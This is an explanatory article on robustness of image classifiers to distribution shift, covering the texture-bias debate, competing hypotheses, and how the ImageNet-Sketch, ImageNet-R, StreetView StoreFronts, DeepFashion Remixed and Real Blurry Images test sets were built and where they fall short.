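# Rendition and real-world shift datasets for testing what makes image classifiers robust

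## The rival claims about what makes image classifiers robust

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of simple numerical operations. Training adjusts the settings of these operations until the network correctly labels a large set of example pictures. Through the 2010s the usual design was the convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and combines their outputs, layer by layer, into more complex features. Almost every experiment in this literature includes ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers.

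The standard training set is ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A validation set of another 50,000 photographs, held out of training, serves as the test. The network gives every class a score for each test image. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class scores highest, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the five highest. Error is 100% minus accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a top-1 accuracy of about 76%, and so a top-1 error of about 24%.

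The validation photographs came from the same collection effort as the training photographs, so they resemble them in subject, framing and style. Such test images, for example a snapshot of a tabby cat on a sofa, are in-distribution (ID; many papers write IID, for "independent and identically distributed"). A painting of the same cat is out-of-distribution (OOD), because ImageNet's makers told their annotators to leave out paintings and drawings. The systematic difference between the two sets of images is a distribution shift. A classifier is robust to a shift if its accuracy holds up under it, but accuracy often falls. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, mention classifiers for diabetic eye disease that developers had tuned in the laboratory and that did worse when health workers in Thailand used them in the field.

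The distinction between natural and synthetic shifts matters a great deal to the dispute. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness. A photograph of a cat in real fog is a natural shift, while the sofa snapshot with fog added by software is a synthetic one. The painted cat also counts as natural by this definition, because nobody has edited the image file.

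### The test sets behind the dispute

Four earlier test sets supplied most of the evidence. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by using software to apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, simulated snow and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation photographs at five levels of severity. Recht and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2 from new photographs, following the original test set's collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14% on the new set, though Engstrom and colleagues later estimated the drop at 3.6% after correcting for statistical biases in how the set was collected.

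*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet as a set of crowd-sourced photographs of objects with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues assembled ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). It contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, and ResNet-50 networks misclassified every photograph.

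Researchers usually report ImageNet-C results as mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, they sum the network's error over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. They then average these ratios over the 15 corruptions, so AlexNet scores 100% and lower is better. Relative mCE first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only how much corruption raises the network's error.

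### Cat shape, elephant skin

The most influential explanation for why image classifiers are fragile came from an experiment that tested both people and networks. Convolutional networks were usually thought to combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, considered the possibility that networks instead rely mostly on local surface patterns such as fur or skin. They first tried silhouettes and edge drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But a network that had only seen photographs might do badly on drawings for other reasons, so this result could not decide between the two explanations. The researchers needed images that were statistically similar to photographs but whose shape and texture indicated different classes.

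The experimenters made such pictures with style transfer, a technique that redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, spread over 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck, and kept only source images that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They combined these into 1,280 cue-conflict images, the best known of which is a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions didn't mention shape or texture. For the networks, the experimenters mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes onto the same 16 categories.

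The score, shape bias, ignores every answer that matches neither category. Of the answers that remain, it is the share that match the shape:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. ResNet-50 labelled the elephant-skinned cat an Indian elephant, with 64% confidence.

Geirhos and colleagues then argued that a network relying on shape should be more robust, because noise, rain and snow easily distort texture but leave outlines mostly intact. To train such a network, they repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. Its shape bias rose to 81%, while its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on the repainted and ordinary images together lowered accuracy by only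 about 1.5 points and reduced the mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%. Repainting also makes the training data more varied, which could explain that gain without shape bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cite work suggesting that stylization may improve robustness independently of shape bias.

The cue-conflict images themselves have drawn heavy criticism. Geirhos and colleagues already noted that many seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 88 people identify the shapes and textures. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could answer with any of the 1,000 classes, they named the shape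 4% of the time on average and the texture 21%, so most answers matched neither. Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

Burgert and colleagues add that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased unsure participants towards shape. They instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid, while people kept 76% of theirs with the finer grid. They infer that these networks depend mainly on local shape, the contours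 of parts, and that better training reduces this dependence.

One objection to that reading is that a drop in accuracy reflects both how much the network needs a cue and how much useful information the alteration destroyed, and smoothing and shuffling may not destroy equal amounts. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated the damage from how far apart the categories remained in a fixed set of handcrafted image features, and compared alterations that did similar damage. All five convolutional networks they tested then lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shape, which again suggests a reliance on texture. However, they had also replaced the shuffling with a smooth warp, so matching the damage may not by itself explain the reversal. The original observation that networks mostly follow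 texture when these particular images force a choice is better supported than any claim about what they need to recognise an ordinary photograph.

### Seven hypotheses in mid-2020

By 2020, texture bias was one of several conflicting ideas about robustness. The August 2020 version of *The Many Faces of Robustness* sets them out as seven hypotheses. Four concern robustness interventions, which are changes to a model or its training meant to raise accuracy under distribution shift. The other three concern the nature of robustness.

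**Larger models.** Hendrycks and Dietterich held that bigger networks are more robust, and Xie and Yuille are cited for the same view. On ImageNet-C, moving from ResNeXt-50 to the larger ResNeXt-101 lowered mCE from 68.2% to 62.2%. Relative mCE also fell, from 88.6% to 80.1%, so the larger network lost less accuracy between clean and corrupted images.

**Self-attention.** Self-attention layers let a network weigh information from distant parts of an image against each other, whereas an ordinary convolution covers only a small neighbourhood. *Natural Adversarial Examples* claims that adding these layers improves robustness. Adding Squeeze-and-Excitation, a form of self-attention, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 6.2%. This evidence is thin because a plain ResNet-152, with three times the layers and no self-attention, reached 6.1%. ImageNet-A was also built from ResNet-50's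 mistakes, which gives almost any different network an advantage over ResNet-50. *Exploring Self-attention for Image Recognition* (2020) separately supported the claim with tests on rotated photographs and on adversarial attacks, which are small alterations computed to fool a network.

**Diverse data augmentation.** Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, asked why it often helps with one corruption and hurts with another. They looked at spatial frequency, which is high for fine grain and low for broad changes of light and dark. Adding random noise to the training images made networks less sensitive to fine grain. This made them better on noise and many kinds of blur but worse on fog and changed contrast. A varied mixture of alterations avoided most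 of this trade-off, so they recommend diverse augmentation. However, the theory doesn't explain why training on noise with the same frequency profile as fog made a network worse on fog, with accuracy at the highest severity falling from 74% to 46%.

**Pretraining.** The network learns first from another, usually larger, dataset and then from ImageNet-1K. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested networks that Facebook had pretrained on about a billion Instagram images. One had exactly the same architecture as a network trained on ImageNet alone, so the comparison is unusually clean. The mCE was 51.7% with the Instagram images and 66.6% without them. Shape bias rose from 25.9% to 39.1% with pretraining, still far below the human figure. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika have also supported the pretraining hypothesis.

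**Texture bias.** The claim, from Geirhos and colleagues, is that convolutional networks lean on texture and that this harms their robustness.

**Only in-distribution accuracy matters.** On this view, a network's accuracy on ordinary test photographs determines how well it does under a natural shift, so the way to make a classifier more robust is to raise that accuracy, and the interventions are a distraction. The August 2020 version cites nobody for this view, and it is hard to find anyone who held it without exceptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich came near it for older designs, concluding that accuracy explained most of the progress on corrupted images between AlexNet and ResNet. Taori and colleagues argued that standard accuracy accounts for many apparent gains in robustness, and they use the term "effective robustness" only for accuracy under shift beyond what standard accuracy predicts.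 But they made an exception for training on larger and more diverse data.

**Synthetic gains do not carry over.** This hypothesis challenges the practice of developing a method on software-made corruptions and calling the result robust. It comes from an earlier paper by Taori and colleagues, *When Robustness Doesn't Promote Robustness*. They later made the milder claim that success on synthetic shifts is "at most weakly predictive" of success on the natural shifts they had available.

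Sketches and paintings make a good test because the hypotheses lead to different expectations about them.

| Hypothesis | What should happen on sketches or paintings |
|---|---|
| Larger models | A ResNet-152 loses less accuracy than a ResNet-50 in going from photographs to paintings. |
| Self-attention | Adding self-attention layers to the same network reduces the loss. |
| Diverse data augmentation | Training on photographs distorted in many ways raises accuracy on paintings, even with no paintings in the training set. |
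| Pretraining | A network that first learned from a larger collection beats one that saw only ImageNet-1K. |
| Texture bias | Accuracy collapses where brushwork or blank paper replaces fur and feathers, and training that disrupts texture wins some of it back. |
| Only in-distribution accuracy matters | Two networks that do equally well on photographs do equally well on paintings, however they learned. |
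| Synthetic gains do not carry over | Methods that help against software-made noise and fog do little or nothing for paintings. |

The claims conflict most sharply over data augmentation, which should help with paintings if Yin and colleagues are right to recommend diversity as a general remedy, but not if gains on corruptions are limited to corruptions. Other pairs of claims are harder to separate. A larger network is usually also more accurate, so a higher score on paintings would be consistent with both the first hypothesis and the sixth. The only way to distinguish them is to compare the size of that gain with the gain on photographs.

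The published version of *The Many Faces of Robustness* keeps the four methods but presents the other claims differently. It describes texture bias and the divide between synthetic and natural shifts as earlier researchers' interpretations of their results, and it treats the emphasis on in-distribution accuracy as a position of Taori and colleagues to argue against. Both versions attribute the deadlock partly to the existing test sets, which changed time, camera, location and other factors all at once and in unspecified ways. Hendrycks and colleagues built new test sets to settle it.

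## How the sketch, rendition, storefront, clothing and blur test sets were built

Hendrycks and colleagues made four of the five test sets. ImageNet-R contains renditions, which are depictions other than ordinary photographs, such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami figures. StreetView StoreFronts (SVSF) contains shopfronts, DeepFashion Remixed (DFR) contains clothing, and Real Blurry Images contains blurred photographs. A group at Carnegie Mellon University made the fifth set, ImageNet-Sketch, a year earlier.

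ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and Real Blurry Images contain only test images and use ImageNet's classes, so researchers can run any existing ImageNet classifier on them without further training. SVSF and DFR have their own classes, such as "bakery" or "long sleeve top", and their own training sets. Testing a method on them requires training a new network first, which is probably one reason they never became as popular as ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

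### ImageNet-Sketch

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, wanted to train classifiers that rely less on small local cues and more on an object's overall structure. Their opening example is telling a tortoise from a sea turtle. People mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a network can do well on photographs by using the background. A black-and-white sketch has no colour and often very little background, which removes most of this shortcut.

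Existing sketch collections had too few classes to test an ImageNet classifier on all 1,000 of its own. The one the group modeled its set on had seven, *Sketchy* had 125, and Google's *Quick Draw!* had 345.

Wang and colleagues built the sketch set by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the standard name of each class, restricting the results to black and white. They collected 100 images per class, then deleted by hand those that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. Some cleaning was unavoidable because class names can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for the crane that is a bird and another for the crane that is a machine. They wanted 50 images per class, the same number as in the ImageNet validation set. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach that number.

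A mirrored drawing of a teapot adds very little information to the original, so the classes with copies have fewer than 50 independent drawings. Wang and colleagues don't report how many classes needed them. Because of the copies, the set also doesn't strictly meet Taori and colleagues' definition of a natural shift, which allows only unmodified images. An image search can't guarantee that every picture is hand-drawn either, and Wang and colleagues call the images "sketch-like".

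Published figures for the size of ImageNet-Sketch disagree. The paper gives 50,000 images, or 50 for each of 1,000 classes. The release page, *ImageNet Sketch* by Wang, Ge and colleagues, gives the same total, as does the *Dataset Card for ImageNet-Sketch* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. But the dataset catalogue for TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, lists 50,889 images in the released files, and Belekar, Minz and Mital (2026) tested their model on the same number in *U-JEPA*. The catalogue also describes the set as having 50 images per class, which can't be true of every class if its total is right.

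The dataset probably had the larger number of images from the start. Wang and colleagues' counts of correctly classified sketches add up to 6,123 for AlexNet, with a reported accuracy of 12.04%, and 6,642 for AlexNet with their training method, with a reported accuracy of 13.06%. Dividing each total by its accuracy gives about 50,860 images both times. So 50,000 looks like a nominal figure, and the paper's experiments seem to have used nearly all of the files that people download today.

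The discrepancy is harmless for most purposes. The 889 extra images are under 2% of the set, so they can't change a network's accuracy by as much as two percentage points. They could still matter when two methods differ by a few tenths of a point and their developers used different versions of the set.

Anyone can download ImageNet-Sketch from Google Drive, Kaggle or Hugging Face, but the terms of use are less clear. The licence field in Hugging Face's metadata is blank, and because the pictures came from an image search, many people may hold rights in them.

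### ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately collected the kinds of images excluded by ImageNet's rule for annotators, "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Despite this rule, a handful of ImageNet classes already contain many renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of "triceratops", which is extinct and so can't be photographed alive.

The researchers found most of the images on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, by searching for the name of a class together with the name of a style, as in "lighthouse cartoon". The styles included art, graffiti, embroidery, origami, painting, sculpture, tattoo, toy, plush object and video game. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then selected the images that were renditions of the class, using an interface adapted from the one Recht and colleagues had used to build ImageNetV2. Finally, graduate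 students checked that each label was correct and removed any image that could take more than one label. This left 30,000 images, an average of 150 per class. The labels name only the object, not the style.

ImageNet-R covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, partly because classes such as "triceratops" already had many renditions in ImageNet and would not have tested a shift. Some objects are also much less popular with artists than others, so renditions of radiators were harder to find than renditions of strawberries. Most importantly, with all 1,000 classes, annotators would have had to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier, which is hard even with photographs. Leaving out such pairs reduces the number of wrong labels and means that the mistakes a network does make are usually bad ones.

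The selection left some pairs of similar classes. The published class list has 31 dog breeds among its 200 classes, including the toy poodle and standard poodle, and the collie and border collie. In a plush toy or a loose ink drawing, the two poodles may differ only in size, which the picture doesn't show.

Using 200 classes makes the task easier, so a score on ImageNet-R is not directly comparable to a score on the full ImageNet validation set. A ResNet-50's error on ordinary photographs is about 24% over all 1,000 classes and 7.9% on these 200. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore compare ImageNet-R with ImageNet-200, the ordinary ImageNet test data for the same 200 classes. Comparing ImageNet-R with ImageNet-Sketch requires the same caution. Belekar and colleagues, for instance, let their model choose among only 200 classes on ImageNet-R but among all 1,000 on ImageNet-Sketch, so random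 guessing would score 0.5% on ImageNet-R and 0.1% on ImageNet-Sketch.

### Shared drawings and known flaws

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch overlap, because Hendrycks and colleagues added drawings from ImageNet-Sketch to ImageNet-R. They don't say how many, but ImageNet-Sketch has roughly 10,000 images in ImageNet-R's 200 classes, so the shared drawings could make up as much as a third of ImageNet-R. If a training method improves accuracy on both sets, some of the improvement may come from the same drawings counted twice, which makes the results weaker evidence than gains on two independent sets.

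Before adding ImageNet-Sketch drawings to ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues removed horizontally mirrored duplicates, entirely black images and all the drawings for the class "pirate ship". These removals are the best available record of what is wrong with ImageNet-Sketch. The mirrored duplicates were presumably the copies that Wang and colleagues had added on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the pirate ship drawings as incorrectly collected but don't explain what went wrong. ImageNet's full name for the class is "pirate, pirate ship", so a likely explanation is that a search for "sketch of pirate" returned drawings of people instead of ships. ImageNet-R's pirate ship class contains images from other sources.

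These corrections apply only to ImageNet-R. ImageNet-Sketch itself still contains the mirrored copies. It also contains the black images and the faulty class, unless the released files have since changed. Hendrycks and colleagues did not need to check the other 800 classes, which may have similar faults, though one faulty class in 1,000 can change a score by only about 0.1 percentage points. Their list of removals does not include rotated copies, so some may remain in ImageNet-R.

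Neither group reports how accurately people classify its images, or a label error rate from an independent check. To support the idea that people cope well with renditions, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 1988 psychology experiment, in which people recognised scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs, and studies showing that chimpanzees can recognise line drawings too. These studies are good evidence that line drawings are fair test material, but they don't show whether people can recognise the subject of a particular piece of graffiti on Flickr, or pick the right one of 31 dog breeds from an embroidered cushion. Without a human score, nobody knows how close to 100% a perfect classifier could get on either set, and some of the errors that researchers attribute to fragile networks may be caused by wrong labels.

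Both sets also consist of images from the open web. That made little difference for networks trained only on ImageNet, but if a model was trained on web images, its training data may include the same pictures or many similar ones.

ImageNet-R is free to download through a public link in Hendrycks and colleagues' code repository. The repository includes a licence file, but a licence from the people who assembled the set may not cover the rights of the Flickr users who posted the pictures.

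### A common error about ImageNet-R

Some descriptions of ImageNet-R wrongly state that it contains only images that ResNet-50 models misclassified, a mistake that would change how to read every result on it. The TensorFlow catalogue entry describes the makers as "keeping only those images that ResNet-50 models fail to correctly classify". The supplement to *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim.

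Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues chose photographs for ImageNet-A that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a ResNet-50 gets almost none of them right. The account of how ImageNet-R was built describes filtering by crowd workers and graduate students, not by a classifier. The scores confirm this, since a ResNet-50 has an error of 63.9% on ImageNet-R and so classifies about 36% of the renditions correctly.

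The false claim in the catalogue is a sentence fragment that starts with a lower-case letter after a full stop, so it may be left over from an entry for ImageNet-A. The two sets are easy to confuse because they have similar names and 200 classes each, and the same research group made both.

ImageNet-A puts ResNet-50, the usual baseline, at a disadvantage against almost any other network, but ImageNet-R does not. So when a larger network or a new training method beats ResNet-50 on renditions, image selection can't explain the improvement.

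### Storefronts and clothing

Hendrycks and colleagues designed SVSF and DFR to change one attribute of the images at a time, which the older test sets had not done. They used the metadata stored with each image to choose training images that shared one value of each attribute, then built test sets in which only one attribute differed from the training images.

The images in SVSF come from Google StreetView. An object detection model found business storefronts in the street scenes and cropped them out. Machine-learning models and human annotators together then labeled each crop with the business type from the matching Google Maps listing. The makers merged types that look alike, such as drugstores and pharmacies, which left 20 classes, including bakery, bank, car wash, dentist, gym, hotel and religious institution.

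The 200,000 training images all show storefronts in the United States, Mexico or Canada, photographed in 2019 with a newer camera system. An in-distribution test set has the same properties. There are four shifted test sets: storefronts from 2018, storefronts from 2017, storefronts photographed with the old camera system, and storefronts in France.

According to the paper's text, each of these test sets has 10,000 images. The appendix table lists 10,000 each for the in-distribution set and the two changed years, but 8,195 for the changed camera and 9,788 for France. The shortfall does little harm, because thousands of images are enough for a reasonably precise error rate. The table's caption also describes the changed camera as "new", which is almost certainly a mistake, since the new system is the one in the training images.

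The bigger problem is that outside researchers can neither repeat the SVSF experiments nor inspect the labels. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the dataset's makers, states that they were unable to release the data publicly. The makers themselves could keep each copy of the dataset for only 30 days, which they give as their reason for testing only data augmentation on SVSF, and not larger models, self-attention or pretraining.

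DFR is a rearrangement of DeepFashion2, an existing collection of clothing images. It has 13 classes, such as trousers, skirt and vest dress. One image can show several garments, so a network has to name all of them, and the usual top-1 accuracy doesn't apply. The makers varied four attributes:

| Attribute | Meaning | In the training set | In the shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much of the image the garment fills | Medium | Small; large |
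| Occlusion | How much of the garment is hidden from the camera | Medium | Slight or none; heavy |
| Viewpoint | Where the camera is relative to the garment | Side or back | Front; not worn |
| Zoom | How far the photographer zoomed in | None | Medium; large |

There are 48,000 training images, one in-distribution test set and eight shifted test sets. The paper's account of them has two inconsistencies, both more serious than those in its account of SVSF.

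The table of sizes lists nine test sets but only eight numbers: 42,640, 7,440, 28,160, 10,360, 480, 11,040, 10,520 and 10,640. There is no way to tell which number is missing. The set with only 480 images is the one with large garments if the gap is at the end of the list, or the one with frontal views if the gap is nearer the beginning. A score on so few images could easily move by several points by chance, so whichever set it is, its result is much less reliable than the other seven for DFR.

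The other inconsistency concerns the viewpoint. According to the text, the training set contains side and back views and a test set contains frontal views. The table of sizes also lists a frontal test set. But the table of results has a column for side and back views among the shifted sets, and none for frontal views. Either the column is mislabelled, or the networks were trained on frontal views and tested on side and back views. The average over all eight sets is still usable, but claims about how networks trained on one view handle another are usable only if someone checks them against the original data.

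### Real Blurry Images

The smallest set tests whether networks that are robust to simulated blur are also robust to real blur. Four of the corruptions in ImageNet-C simulate blur from poor focus, frosted glass, camera movement and zooming during the exposure. To collect real examples, Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry" and gathered 1,000 photographs in 100 classes.

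That makes ten photographs per class on average, too few to draw conclusions about any single class. The overall error rate is also uncertain. For a network that misclassifies a little over half of the photographs, sampling alone gives a 95% margin of about ±3 percentage points. Comparisons between two networks are somewhat more precise because both are tested on the same photographs, but a difference of a point or two is still weak evidence that one is better.

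The search finds photographs that people described as blurry when posting them, so the set may include both failed pictures and ones whose blur the poster liked. Hendrycks and colleagues describe filtering by crowd workers and students for ImageNet-R but mention none for this set.

### What each test set can isolate

In ImageNet-C, the blurred and sharp pictures are the same photograph, so any loss of accuracy must come from the blur. The five newer sets instead compare one collection of pictures with another, and the collections may differ in ways that their makers didn't choose.

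| Test set | Intended change | What else changes, or may change |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | Photographs to black-and-white sketches | Texture, colour and background all go at once; artists also simplify shapes |
| ImageNet-R | Photographs to renditions in many styles | Texture, colour, context and shape |
| SVSF, year or camera | Date of the photograph, or camera system | Nothing obvious to the makers |
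| SVSF, country | North America to France | Architecture, storefront design, and probably the language of the signs |
| DFR | Size, occlusion, viewpoint or zoom | A garment that nobody is wearing also lacks a body to give it shape |
| Real Blurry Images | Sharp photographs to blurred ones | Subject, framing and the cause of the blur |

ImageNet-R has the most mixed shift of these sets. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise that renditions have different textures from photographs, and they use the set to test the claim that networks depend too much on texture. But an origami swan differs from a real one in more than its paper texture. It has straight edges, may be bright red, and is probably standing on a desk. A tattoo of a swan is surrounded by skin instead of water. A network could fail on such pictures for any of these reasons, so the set can show that one training method handles renditions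 better than another, but not that texture was the reason. ImageNet-Sketch is more uniform, and all its images lack colour, but texture and background disappear together there too.

SVSF and DFR come closer to a controlled experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the shifts in these sets don't change texture, which confounds results on other test sets. This is plausible for year and camera, since they could find no conspicuous and consistent signs of either in the pictures. It is less convincing for country. They noticed different architectural styles and storefront designs in France, and different buildings often have different materials, so a change of country can change texture along with many other things in the picture.

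Another weakness of the country test is that its labels depend on matching each storefront to the right Google Maps listing. If the matching were less accurate in France than in North America, a network would appear to lose accuracy in France even if it recognised French shops just as well. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how accurate the labels are for either region, and nobody else can check because the data are not public.

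## Training changes tested on sketches, renditions and blurred photographs

The simplest way to test a robustness intervention is to change one thing about a network's design or training and compare the errors of the original and changed versions on the same shifted images. If the versions differ in only that respect, and the difference in error is too large to be chance, the change must have caused it. Wang and colleagues tested AlexNet this way on ImageNet-Sketch in 2019, and Hendrycks and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R and Real Blurry Images in 2020. The scores from both studies, like the others from 2019 to 2021, are far below what models trained on web images have since reached.

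### A penalty on local cues

Wang and colleagues devised patch-wise adversarial regularization (PAR) to reduce a network's reliance on local cues. An early layer of a convolutional network turns each small region of an image into a short list of numbers. PAR adds a side classifier that predicts the object's class from one region's list, using the same settings for every region. Training makes the side classifier as accurate as possible while adjusting the early layer so that the side classifier fails. The whole network must still label the image correctly, so if no single region is enough to predict the class, the later layers must combine regions.

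In symbols, x is a training image with label y, g is the early layer, f is the rest of the network and h is the side classifier. The early layer describes N regions, and gᵢ(x) is its description of region i. The loss ℓ is high when a classifier gives the correct class a low probability. Averaged over the training images, the main network minimises

ℓ(f(g(x)), y) − (λ/N) Σᵢ ℓ(h(gᵢ(x)), y)

while the side classifier minimises

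(λ/N) Σᵢ ℓ(h(gᵢ(x)), y).

Because of the minus sign in the first expression, training pushes the early layer to increase the side classifier's mistakes, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Wang and colleagues add the penalty only after training the network in the ordinary way. They warn that λ = 1, which worked on small images of digits, is too strong for ImageNet unless the training steps are smaller.

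A check on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, suggests that the penalty removes some but not all of the early layer's local information about the class. The side classifier's accuracy fell from about 20% before the penalty to 15% after it, and guessing would give 10%.

For the sketch test, Wang and colleagues took an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet and trained it with PAR for five more epochs, or passes through the training photographs. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.04% to 13.06%. Both the original and the retrained network recognised 5,025 of the sketches. The retrained network also recognised 1,617 that the original had got wrong, but it missed 1,098 that the original had got right. The gains included Afghan hounds that the original had labelled as mops and stethoscopes that it had labelled as hooks, which fits the idea that it relied on parts.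 The losses included keyboards with missing keys, which the retrained network labelled as crossword puzzles. Wang and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples illustrate the idea but don't test it.

PAR's gain also looks small in other comparisons. HEX, an earlier method for removing texture statistics, reached 12.92%. With extra data augmentation, PAR reached 14.94%, so the augmentation helped more than the penalty had. Wang and colleagues don't report results for five more epochs without the penalty, so part of the one-point gain may come from the extra training.

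### Random convolutions

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, scrambled the texture of the training images themselves and got a much larger gain. For each training photograph, their program picks a width of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels for a new filter, fills the filter with random numbers, and slides it over the photograph to produce a colour image.

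Shapes mostly survive because the same filter applies everywhere in the image. A brown horse in a green field might become a purple horse in an orange field, but patches of the horse that looked alike still look alike, so the outline remains. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how much a random filter can stretch or shrink the difference between two patches. The bound is loose, so they also measured the effect on real images. For 80% of pairs of patches, the difference after filtering was between 0.56 and 2.87 times the original. Details smaller than the filter are lost, so a wider filter destroys coarser texture.

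One version of the method replaces half of the photographs with filtered ones. The other blends every photograph with its filtered copy in random proportions. Both versions also use a consistency loss. The network labels three randomly altered copies of the same photograph, giving three sets of class probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ with average p̄, and training minimises

ordinary loss + λ Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ p̄).

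KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The added term therefore pushes the network to give the same answer regardless of texture. Xu and colleagues set λ to 10.

| Network and training | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, Wang and colleagues' baseline | 12.04% |
| with PAR | 13.06% |
| AlexNet, Xu and colleagues' baseline | 10.28% |
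| with random convolutions, replacing photographs | 18.09% |
| with random convolutions, blended | 16.91% |
| AlexNet with style transfer | 17.62% |
| ResNet-18, Xu and colleagues' baseline | 20.23% |
| with random convolutions, replacing photographs | 28.79% |
| with random convolutions, blended | 30.70% |

The two AlexNet baselines differ by 1.8 points because Wang and colleagues started from an existing trained network, whereas Xu and colleagues trained their own from scratch for 90 epochs. That difference is larger than PAR's entire gain. It is therefore fairer to compare each method with its own baseline, which gives a gain of 1.0 point for PAR and 7.8 for random convolutions. This comparison is still imperfect, because PAR was applied for five epochs to a network that was already trained, whereas random convolutions were used from the start of training.

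Sketches lack colour as well as texture, so a network might improve on them just by learning to ignore colour. Xu and colleagues tested this on PACS, a smaller collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They trained an AlexNet on the other three kinds of image and tested it on the sketches, with five runs per method. Average accuracy was 55.3% with ordinary training, 60.1% when all the images were grey, and 62.4% with random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation. Blended random convolutions reached 69.7%, or 72.0% with the consistency loss, so ignoring colour explains only part of the gain. However, the consistency loss lowered accuracy on photographs in the corresponding test from 86.6% to 81.8%.

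Random convolutions also raised AlexNet's shape bias, from 25.4% to 48.2% when the convolved images replaced the photographs and to 54.9% when they were blended with them. Despite its higher shape bias, the blended version recognised fewer sketches than the replacement version, so a higher shape bias was only a rough sign of better sketch recognition.

### The methods in the ImageNet-R comparison

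Hendrycks and colleagues compared a wider range of changes, most of them on ResNet-50. Several are forms of data augmentation:

- **Style transfer** repaints the training photographs in the styles of artworks, as Geirhos and colleagues had done.
- **AugMix** applies random combinations of simple operations to a photograph, such as shifting it, reducing its number of tones or inverting its bright areas, and blends the results with the original. Xu and colleagues borrowed both the blending and the consistency loss from AugMix.
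- **Speckle noise** multiplies each pixel by a random factor close to 1.
- **Adversarial training** alters each image during training in the way that most confuses the current network. In this case no pixel could change by more than 4 of its 255 brightness levels.

Hendrycks and colleagues invented DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a damaged image-to-image network, one that takes in a picture and outputs another. They used CAE, which compresses and reconstructs images, and EDSR, which sharpens low-resolution ones. Normally, either network's output looks much like its input. While the network is running, DeepAugment picks random layers and sets some of the weights (the network's learned settings) to zero, flips their signs or transposes them. It makes similar changes to the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. The object is usually still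 recognisable in the output, but with strange colours, smears and textures. Hendrycks and colleagues ran all of ImageNet-1K through both damaged networks and trained the classifier on the two distorted copies together with the originals.

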